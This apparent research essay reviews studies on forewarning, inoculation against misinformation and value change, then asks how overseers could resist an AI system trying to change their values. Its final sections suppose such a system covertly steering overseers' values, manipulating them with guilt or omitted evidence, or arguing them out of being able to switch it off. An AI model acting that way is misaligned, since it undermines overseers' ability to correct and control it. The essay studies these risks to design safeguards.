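Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught people a rule for judging advertisements that rely on authority. Such an advertisement is legitimate if the person in it is a real expert on the subject, and illegitimate if, for example, the person is an actor dressed as one. After the lesson, people found advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate authorities more persuasive. Blanket distrust can't explain this result, because it would have made both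 kinds less persuasive.

In a second study, the lesson carried over to new advertisements, lasted beyond the original session and still worked outside the laboratory. But people tend to think that deceptive advertising fools only others, and the third study found that the lesson worked best when the researchers dispelled this belief. They had participants evaluate an advertisement and then showed them that its bogus authority had fooled them. Besides a warning, participants got a rule for what to look for and proof that they needed it. They could also apply the rule by checking who was speaking, but there is no comparably simple way to check whether an argument about ethics is sound.

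### Fake news and the dispute over inoculation

Research on misinformation has an advantage over most persuasion research because there is an independent record of which headlines are true. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) cites a 2020 experiment that tested something close to a bare warning. Clayton and colleagues gave people a general warning about misleading information on social media, and belief in both false and true headlines fell.

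This side effect is harmful, but it doesn't prove that discernment stayed the same. Checking that requires calculating sensitivity. Suppose the listener in the worked example went from accepting 70% of sound arguments and 40% of unsound ones to accepting 65% and 15%. Both figures would have fallen, but d′ would have risen to 1.42.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of *Go Viral!* and *Bad News*, two online games based on inoculation. Those studies had mostly compared average ratings before and after play. The reanalysis used receiver operating characteristic curves, which suit data from rating scales. If people rate headlines from 1 to 7, each point on the scale can serve as a threshold, which gives one hit rate and one false alarm rate. Plotting these pairs produces a curve, and the better people discriminate, the further it bows towards the top left corner. Unlike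 d′, this method doesn't require both kinds of headline to follow bell curves of equal width.

When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players rated more items of both kinds as false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that players might demand more evidence before believing a headline, or every headline might seem less believable to them. The data would look the same either way, although a person who deliberately demands more evidence could presumably demand less from a trustworthy source.

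Researchers who favour inoculation replied with a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall.

The number of participants makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't rule out flaws in the design. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise, running more of them doesn't help. He adds that a separate team, Hoes and colleagues (2024), collected new data and found that people became more sceptical but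 no better at telling true information from false. The meta-analysis nevertheless moved Stafford some way back towards thinking that inoculation works.

*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, by Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, may help reconcile these results. In five studies with 7,286 participants, they tested an inoculation video that taught people to recognise emotional manipulation. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the video helped people recognise it but didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. People got better at telling them apart if they were first prompted to think about accuracy. The researchers suggest that people often overlook accuracy when they read social media, so they may notice that a headline is manipulative without asking whether it is true.

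Stephan Lewandowsky is an author of both this paper and the meta-analysis, so the two results don't come from entirely separate groups of researchers. The findings also may not conflict. Simchon and colleagues measured how well people separated reliable from unreliable news, and a video about emotional language should help when the unreliable items use more emotional language. It won't help when true headlines are emotional too, or when false ones are calm. I suspect that this training mostly teaches people to detect the features it describes, and that any gain in truth judgements depends on how closely those features correlate with falsehood in the test.

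*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* found a similarly narrow gain from an inoculation about accuracy. Participants judged four kinds of statement, true or false and for or against climate action. The inoculation made them slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delay (a standardised effect of 0.11). Their judgments of the other three kinds didn't meaningfully change, so they hadn't become distrustful of everything, but they also hadn't become better at catching falsehoods that supported climate action. The analysis was exploratory and the effect was tiny, so this is weak evidence for any broader improvement.

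People often accept weaker evidence for claims they like than for claims they dislike, so a single threshold for evidence can't describe their vigilance. A warning that raised the threshold only for unwelcome arguments would leave people as gullible as before towards their own side. Most experiments on forewarning would not reveal this, because the speaker always opposes the listener's view.

These results are not very encouraging for a bare announcement of intent. Inoculation teaches people something about how misleading messages work, yet it is still uncertain whether this makes them better at judging truth, and an announcement teaches them less. The easiest improvement might be to add a reminder to ask whether each claim is true, though the evidence for such reminders comes from studies of headlines rather than long arguments.

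### A warning about a chatbot that was right

Most experiments on AI persuasion use policy questions on which reasonable people disagree, so it is hard to tell whether a warned person who resists has made a mistake. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, chose questions on which academic economists largely agree. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six views that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that a government's budget works like a household's. ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), instructed to remain truthful, then tried to change each person's mind over three rounds.

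Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read that AI models can have biases in no particular political direction, and that the companies try to correct them. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these groups also read about the possible political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

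| | No warning | Partisan bias | Partisan bias, with Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | 1.20 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Reduction in persuasion | – | 23% | 28% |

The interval around the 28% estimate runs from 16% to 40%. With the stronger warning, 22.1% of people completely reversed their view, compared with 34.4% without a warning. Both partisan warnings also reduced persuasion more than the neutral statement about bias did, so people were reacting to the claim that the chatbot favoured their opponents, not just to a reminder that AI can be biased.

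If we accept the economists' consensus, the warning kept people from accepting a good deal of correct information, which makes this experiment some of the best evidence that warnings do harm. But it can't show whether warned people were better or worse at telling true claims from false ones, because the chatbot never argued for a falsehood and the experiment therefore measured only hits, not false alarms, in signal detection terms.

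With the warning, complete reversals fell from 34.4% to 22.1%, a drop of 0.37 on the z scale. For discernment to improve, the warning would have to cause a larger drop when the chatbot argues for a falsehood, which the study didn't test. If such a chatbot converted 20% of unwarned people, for example, it would have to convert fewer than about 11% of warned people. This is possible, since false claims may be harder to defend when people push back, but nothing in the data suggests that it would happen.

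The transcripts show why effort is a poor sign of good judgement. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of conversations and pick the one in which the person was more argumentative or more dismissive. People who received the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, but were not noticeably more dismissive. Yet they ended up further from the economists' view than people who argued less. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warning gave them a partisan motive to defend their opinion.

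The results don't fully fit that account. The warning worked about as well whether or not the misconception matched the position of the person's own party, and it worked no better among the strongest partisans. People may have been resisting the messenger rather than protecting a party line. The warning also had no detectably different effect on people who said they knew more about the topic, though such knowledge might be expected to help them recognise a good argument.

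The stronger warning also made people less willing to use AI again to challenge their political and economic opinions (d = −0.20). People who avoid these conversations will miss later corrections as well as attempts at manipulation.

These warnings told people the chatbot was biased, which an announcement of intent doesn't do. But an announcement may still weaken sound arguments just as much. Warnings about an intent to persuade or manipulate cut persuasion by about half in the experiments by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and by Orchinik and Rand, compared with 28% here. The experiments differ too much for a close comparison, but if such warnings weaken good and bad arguments alike, they could lead people to reject at least as much correct information as the bias warnings did. A plainer announcement might do less harm, since it made no detectable difference when Costello and colleagues' chatbot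 argued against conspiracy theories.

### Does learning how AI works make people more selective?

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried education instead of a warning. They built LLMimic, a game-like tutorial in which people play a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose between responses to earn a reward. They also see how a model can pick up stereotypes and learn to use emotional appeals. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

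The 274 participants then each talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means, without naming a cause, and one helped them book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" options. This setup comes closer to comparing honest and dishonest requests than the experiments on political persuasion do.

The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, with an interval from 4% to 65%. If 60% of the control group had agreed, for example, a 42% reduction in the odds would mean that about 47% of the trained group did. The share who were persuaded was lower in all three scenarios, including the charitable one, so on this measure the training looks like general resistance.

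Fan and colleagues point to the amounts people gave as a sign that training improved their judgment. Among those who agreed to give, trained people gave more to the charity than untrained people did ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43.18 compared with $60.82).

This result is suggestive at most. The study had about 46 people for each combination of training and scenario, and only some of them paid. The comparison also leaves out everyone who refused, and the tutorial changed who refused. If it put off lukewarm donors, the remaining donors would be more generous on average even if nobody had decided to give more. Declining to donate also isn't an error the way believing a false headline is, so the charity request is an imperfect stand-in for a sound argument.

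The trip-planning experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues is also evidence against assuming that discernment in one setting carries over to another. Participants who were better at recognising misinformation flagged somewhat more of the chatbot's manipulative messages (a correlation of .19), but they followed its suggestions about as often as everyone else. People flagged flattery and excessive agreement in 4% of cases and followed the suggestion 77% of the time. They flagged claims to human feelings or experiences in 14% of cases and still followed the suggestion 73% of the time. Noticing a tactic and acting on that knowledge seem to be separate skills, so a test of only the first will overstate how well people are protected.

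### Crossing a warning with the quality of the argument

In the most direct experiment, half the participants would learn that the chatbot intends to change their minds. Within each half, some would hear sound arguments and the others unsound ones. If the warning improved judgement, sound arguments would be more persuasive than unsound ones by a wider margin among warned participants than among unwarned ones.

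Such a study wouldn't need an unusually large sample. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100, and the warning widens the gap between sound and unsound arguments from 10 points to 18. If people's answers varied as much as they did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, for which they recruited 1,500 people, the study would need about 360 people in each group, or slightly over 1,400 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

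For factual questions, the researchers could have the chatbot defend a true claim to some people and a false one to others. Values are harder to test because people disagree about which moral conclusions are correct, but an experimenter can introduce a flaw into an argument without taking a side on its conclusion. Two groups could hear the same case for giving more weight to animal suffering, except that one version misreports the evidence on whether fish feel pain, or includes a step that doesn't follow from the one before. Discerning listeners should find the flawed version less persuasive, whatever their views on animal suffering.

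## What follows for an AI that wants to change its overseers' values?

An experiment with sound and flawed arguments about animal suffering would resemble the overseers' situation more than most of the research described so far, which measured opinions on topics such as exams, subway fares and taxes. Values may be harder to change than opinions because so much else depends on them, or easier because people seldom have to defend them, and there is some evidence for both.

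### Do findings about opinions apply to values?

The social psychologist Milton Rokeach distinguished values from attitudes by their scope. A person has many thousands of attitudes, each about a particular object or situation, but only a few dozen values, which are general standards for how to behave or what to want from life, such as honesty or equality. Many attitudes depend on each value, so an AI system that changed how much an overseer cares about equality could affect many later decisions without mentioning any of them.

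Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, expect direct persuasion to meet more resistance when it targets values, because values are closer to people's sense of who they are. They infer this by analogy from research on attitudes, and say evidence on value change is scarce. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, say researchers are still trying to work out how far they can induce people to change their values.

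The most useful figures come from Johnson and Eagly (1989). *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* combined 38 studies of persuasive messages and compared people to whom the topic mattered more with people to whom it mattered less. A minus sign in the table means that the people to whom it mattered more changed their opinions less.

| Why the topic mattered | All messages | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
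|---|---|---|---|
| It touched on people's values | −0.48 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| It affected outcomes they cared about | +0.02 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| Their answer would affect how others saw them | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

When a topic affected people's own outcomes, strong arguments persuaded them more and weak arguments persuaded them less, as one would expect if they were scrutinizing the arguments. When a topic involved their values, both kinds persuaded them less, which looks mostly like resistance. Overseers will often have both their outcomes and their values at stake. They may judge an argument about their own workload on its merits but resist an equally good one about the moral standing of animals.

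Both patterns are less certain than the table suggests. In 10 of the 15 studies on values, researchers sorted people by their existing views or memberships, so the more involved people may also have known more or felt more certain. The strong and weak messages in that row came from different studies, and the average shrinks to −0.32 without three outliers. The pattern for personal outcomes came almost entirely from studies by Petty, Cacioppo and other researchers connected with Ohio State University. In other researchers' studies, the average effect was indistinguishable from zero for both strong and weak arguments.

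Johnson and Eagly also did not study warnings. The forewarning experiments on involvement mostly varied personal outcomes, such as whether a new exam would affect the students who heard about it. Predicting that a warning will make people defend their values requires combining the two sets of results.

The dissertation *Opening the mind before it closes* found that people who considered a message in light of their important values processed it more thoroughly and formed attitudes that were harder to change later. A persuader who shows overseers how an argument follows from something they already value might therefore get a careful hearing, and any change of mind might be hard to reverse.

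### Values that people rarely defend

Most of Johnson and Eagly's studies on values used public controversies, which participants often knew a lot about. Other values are rarely challenged. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, argued that many values are truisms in McGuire's sense. In their first experiment, asking people to analyse their reasons for particular values was enough to change how they rated those values. People with well-rehearsed reasons should have given much the same ratings afterwards. In the second experiment, the analysis changed people's values only if the researchers had not given them supporting reasons.

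In these experiments, people's values changed without anyone arguing against them. An AI system could unsettle an overseer's view by politely asking why human suffering should count for more than animal suffering, before making any argument itself. A warning alone might not help much against this.

Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003), in *The vulnerability of values to attack*, tested whether preparing a defence of a value helps people resist an attack on it. Participants read a message against equality, and those who had first prepared a defence of equality were less persuaded than those who had prepared nothing. In a second experiment, participants who had both prepared a defence and read reasons supplied by the researchers resisted most. The statistical analysis suggested that preparation worked by leading people to counterargue more.

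Maio and Olson found that thinking up reasons for their values changed people's values even without an attack. Bernard and colleagues compared people after an attack and found that preparing reasons beforehand had helped protect their values. Both effects could occur in the same overseer, who may shift slightly while writing down reasons for a value and still withstand a later challenge better than a colleague who wrote nothing.

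### How researchers changed values without announcing it

Rokeach's method, value self-confrontation, is the closest precedent for deliberately changing someone's values. *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (McLellan, 1974), a doctoral thesis from Rokeach's group, describes the procedure used at Michigan State University. Students ranked 18 values by importance and guessed how other students would rank them. They then learned that students on average put freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's.

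Next, the students saw that civil rights activists ranked equality far higher than opponents of civil rights did. The experimenter suggested that the opponents might want freedom only for themselves. The students then compared these results with their own rankings. Rokeach expected those who considered themselves fair-minded but had ranked equality low to feel dissatisfied with themselves and revise their values.

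In the main experiment, students who went through this session generally ranked freedom and equality higher afterwards, while a control group did not. The researchers tested them again up to 17 months later. These students were also more likely than the control group to do things like join the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The forewarning experiments include no comparable results.

Rokeach's group did not announce its aim. In the booklet for his own experiment with 300 students, McLellan described the session as part of a "scientific survey of value systems" and said the questionnaires would also "serve as a teaching device". He offered students "interesting insights" into themselves, but did not say that he hoped they would rank equality higher. The booklet presented the interpretation openly and asked students whether they agreed with it, so they could examine the argument without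 knowing its purpose.

McLellan denied that this was persuasion. He argued that the experimenter can only move values towards what people already believe about themselves. As an example, he cited the researcher Waddell's attempt to make black college students more militant by setting "a world at peace" against a "black value system". The students' rankings changed at first, but the effect was gone three weeks later. McLellan suggested that they had never thought of themselves as opposed to peace. This is hard to check, because nobody in this line of research had measured people's self-image, and any failure could be explained this way. Even if he is right, the limit gives overseers little protection. Most people consider themselves kind and fair, and a persuader can present many different moral conclusions as ones a kind and fair person would accept.

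Value self-confrontation may work without concealment. *Value self confrontation as a method to aid in weight loss* reports a field experiment with 87 overweight adults. Those who went through a version of the method lost more weight over two months than those in a discussion group or an untreated group, and they kept it off for another year. They presumably knew that the researchers wanted them to lose weight, and wanted it too, whereas overseers might not share an AI system's goal.

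### Chatbots that shift values

Several experiments have measured people's values or moral views after they talked to chatbots. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report changes that lasted. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that language models with a built-in moral outlook shifted people's moral inclinations, and that the effects also persisted. One of these models made people more utilitarian, or more inclined to judge actions by their overall benefits and harms.

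*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) differs because its chatbots were there to help people think. The researchers asked 200 adults to write advice on three dilemmas and fill in a values questionnaire each time. Before writing about the second dilemma, some participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, introduced as a thinking partner. The others read a fixed AI-written response to the same dilemma. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards values focused on themselves.

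A disclosure of intent would not have covered this shift, because there was no intent to disclose. An AI system that honestly announces each attempt to change its overseers' values could still influence those values unintentionally through thousands of ordinary conversations. The shift in this experiment was temporary, but participants had only one conversation, while overseers would talk to the system every day.

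None of these findings shows how an announcement affects an attempt to change values.

### Conflicting predictions

Overseers care about the outcome, and in the experiments on involvement, warnings reduced persuasion far more among people with something at stake. Johnson and Eagly's results also suggest that people will be hard to persuade on topics tied to their values. Both findings predict that overseers will resist strongly, at least on values they have had to defend before.

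But an AI system known to reason better than its overseers is an expert speaker, and warnings about experts usually moved people towards the expert's position before they heard any argument. No experiment shows which effect is stronger when an expert challenges something people care about. If Wood and Quinn are right that early agreement protects people from feeling gullible, this shift towards the speaker could be weaker here, because an overseer might feel little embarrassment at losing an argument to a system that reasons better than everyone. The overseer might still defer because the system is usually right.

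An overseer will probably defer more to the system on questions that seem factual. People agreed with speakers before hearing them much more on factual questions than on matters of opinion, and many people doubt that anyone is an expert on values. But moral arguments usually contain factual steps. An overseer might accept on the system's word that fish feel pain, reject the conclusion that fishing is wrong, and find that conclusion harder to reject a month later because they already accept the factual step.

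Overseers may also pay less attention to a notice as they get used to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that repeated exposure may weaken the effect of their intent disclosure. Repetition could also strengthen the system's influence. Bardi and Goodwin argue that a single challenge to a value usually causes only a temporary change, because people return to their old priorities. If people meet the same challenge repeatedly, each occasion reminds them of the earlier conclusion, until the new priority becomes the usual one.

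Some value change can happen without any argument. Bardi and Goodwin describe how people absorb the values of those around them, and cite a 1991 study by Chatman in which new employees' values changed as they spent time with mentors at work. An overseer who relies on an AI system every day might similarly adopt the interpretations of events in its output. Counterarguing seems to explain much of the resistance after a warning, but it would be little use here because there is no argument to counter.

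So an announcement may protect overseers quite well in the meeting where they hear it and rather poorly over the following year.

### Who gives the notice, and what it includes

The evidence favours having someone other than the AI system deliver the notice. In the face-to-face experiments on conflicts of interest, people felt more pressure to comply when the adviser disclosed the conflict than when a third party did. A third party can also check the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the organisation running the system reports, and could mislead people, so they want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. An AI system's account of its own aims raises the same concern, so someone would have to compare that account with the system's instructions and past conversations.

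Naming the direction of the intended change has a clearer benefit for monitoring than for resistance. Orchinik and Rand could not detect any extra resistance from a specific warning. But if the notice names the direction, overseers can look for opposing arguments in advance, and colleagues can check later whether the overseers' values moved that way. Naming the direction also makes it possible for overseers to agree with the position before they hear the arguments. They could reduce this risk by postponing any decision until they have heard the arguments and the replies.

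Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the European Union's rules on political advertising as a model. These require advertisers to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain the main criteria and the logic behind them. A similar notice for overseers would name any person who set the aim and list the information about each overseer that the system uses to tailor its arguments.

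### Keeping a record of what overseers believed

To tell whether the system has changed their values, overseers need a record of those values from before it started, because memory is a poor substitute. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, secretly altered people's answers to political questions and then presented the altered answers as their own. Participants corrected only half of the changes. Their attitudes shifted towards the false answers and stayed that way a week later, especially if the researchers had asked them to explain the answers. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the changes, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

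The record therefore has to be stored where the AI system cannot edit it. If the system summarised an overseer's past views and got them slightly wrong, the overseer might accept the summary and give reasons for it.

Maio and Olson found that analysing the reasons for a value can change it, so overseers could rate their values first and only then write down their reasons, with supporting material in front of them. This record would be useful mainly for detecting change afterwards. The ratings alone probably wouldn't make anyone more resistant to persuasion, since in Rokeach's method students' values changed about as much when they did not rank them first.

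It cannot identify the cause, though. People's values also shift when they become parents or move to another country, and Bardi and Goodwin cite studies in which people valued security more after terrorist attacks. An organisation could keep a few comparable overseers away from the system's moral arguments and record their values on the same dates. If only the exposed overseers' values changed, the system would be the likely cause. The unexposed overseers could also review any decision that depended on the change.

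### Time, outside arguments and reminders

Time to think helps most when it comes before the argument. In the forewarning experiments, a few minutes' delay made people more resistant on topics that mattered to them, unless an unrelated task filled the time. Overseers who get the notice between other meetings may have little chance to prepare. Time alone may not be enough for values they have never examined, because they may have no reasons to recall.

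If single challenges mostly cause temporary changes, a second delay of several weeks, between the argument and any decision, would let those changes fade before anyone acted on them. Some changes would outlast the delay. The changes Rokeach produced evidently lasted much longer, and in the sleeper effect, opinions can move towards a message over time. Overseers should therefore reread the original arguments and the objections before deciding, instead of relying on the impression that remains.

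The experiments by Bernard and colleagues, among the few to test a defence of values directly, support having a third party supply counterarguments. The results suggest that overseers should write their own defence and then read someone else's, since that combination protected people best. Such a defence can protect mistaken values too, so the third party should also explain what is right in the system's case.

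How often to repeat the notice depends on how quickly people stop paying attention to it, which nobody has measured for this kind of notice. People seem most likely to tune out a permanent banner, which is another reason to tie reminders to new arguments and decisions. The experiments with alerts during conversations partly support this, although those alerts did more than restate an aim.

### When would a notice do more good than harm?

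A notice that weakens the system's bad arguments may weaken its good ones as well. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the probability that the AI system is right about the change it wants. A right change brings a benefit B, and a wrong one does harm H. Without a notice, the expected result is

pB − (1 − p)H

If a notice halves right and wrong changes alike, it halves this whole expression. The difference it makes is therefore

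½[(1 − p)H − pB]

This is positive, meaning the notice helps, when (1 − p)H is greater than pB. If a wrong change does three times as much harm as a right one does good (H = 3B), the notice helps as long as p is below 0.75. The table uses B = 10 and H = 30.

| Chance that the AI is right | Expected result without a notice | With a notice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | −5 | +5 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
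| 90% | +6 | +3 | −3 |

In this model, a notice that doesn't help overseers tell good changes from bad is never the best choice. When the system is right half the time, preventing all of its influence would raise the result from −10 to 0, twice the improvement from a notice. When the system is right 90% of the time, giving no notice would be better. The stronger case for a notice is that it might help overseers tell good changes from bad.

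Suppose the notice prevented 60% of wrong changes, which is a guess, and 28% of right ones, which is the reduction DiGiuseppe and Robison found when they warned people about a chatbot that argued for economists' views. With H = 3B, the notice would then help whenever p was below about 0.87. If it prevented 30% of wrong changes and 50% of right ones, it would help only when p was below about 0.64. Nobody yet knows which pair of figures is closer to the truth.

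A wrong change to overseers' values would probably do more harm than a right one would do good, mainly because a wrong change is harder to undo than a missed one. The system or a colleague can repeat a good argument next year if overseers reject it, but overseers who accept a bad argument will judge later ones by their new values and may see nothing to correct. Delay can also do harm. If overseers were wrong about animal suffering, for example, another year's delay would prolong that suffering.

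Estimating p is harder for values than for economics because people disagree about what it means to be right. One workable standard is whether overseers would still endorse the change after hearing the best objections and taking time to reflect. They should also estimate p separately for each argument, because a system that is right about most things may be wrong much more often on the questions where it tries to change its overseers' values, especially if the change would give it more freedom.

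### Do overseers have a right to know?

Some people would say overseers should get a notice whatever the calculation shows. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed. They cite *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, and a 2025 work by Noggle.

A surgeon has to tell a patient about the risks of an operation, even if almost every patient goes ahead anyway, because the risks are relevant to a decision that belongs to the patient. Overseers likewise have the authority to decide which values guide their work. Knowing that someone wants to change those values is relevant to how they listen, whom they consult and whether they continue the conversation. A system that hides its aim takes those choices from them, even if its arguments are sound and they end up with better values.

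On this view, a notice that changes nobody's mind has not failed. A drawback is that the view requires a notice even when the system is very probably right and the notice will make overseers reject a good argument. Anyone who accepts the view has to say whether the duty to give notice still holds when the stakes for third parties, such as animals or future people, are very high.

The duty to announce an intent to persuade also seems weaker when the intent is obvious. Nobody expects a barrister to tell the jury that she is trying to persuade them. If overseers ask an AI system for the best case against their policy, they already know the answer is meant to be persuasive. The duty matters most when the system appears to be doing something else, such as summarising a report, while choosing examples to change what the reader cares about.

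A more serious objection is that disclosure doesn't make influence proper. An AI system could truthfully announce its aim and then leave out the strongest opposing evidence, play on an overseer's guilt, or raise the subject again whenever the overseer was tired. In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot that promoted books openly sold more of them than the one that tried to hide its promotion. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers exaggerated more after a disclosure. Developers can even use a notice as an excuse, by treating continued conversation as consent.

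Defenders of disclosure can accept all this and still hold that concealment is one wrong among several. They would then need rules about evidence, emotional pressure and persistence as well as a requirement to give notice. They would also have to decide whether some aims are improper even when the system pursues them openly and argues well. An AI system that tries to persuade its overseers to care less about being able to switch it off has an interest in the outcome, as a company does when it lobbies its auditor for looser standards. Most people would not think the company solved that problem by announcing the lobbying in advance.
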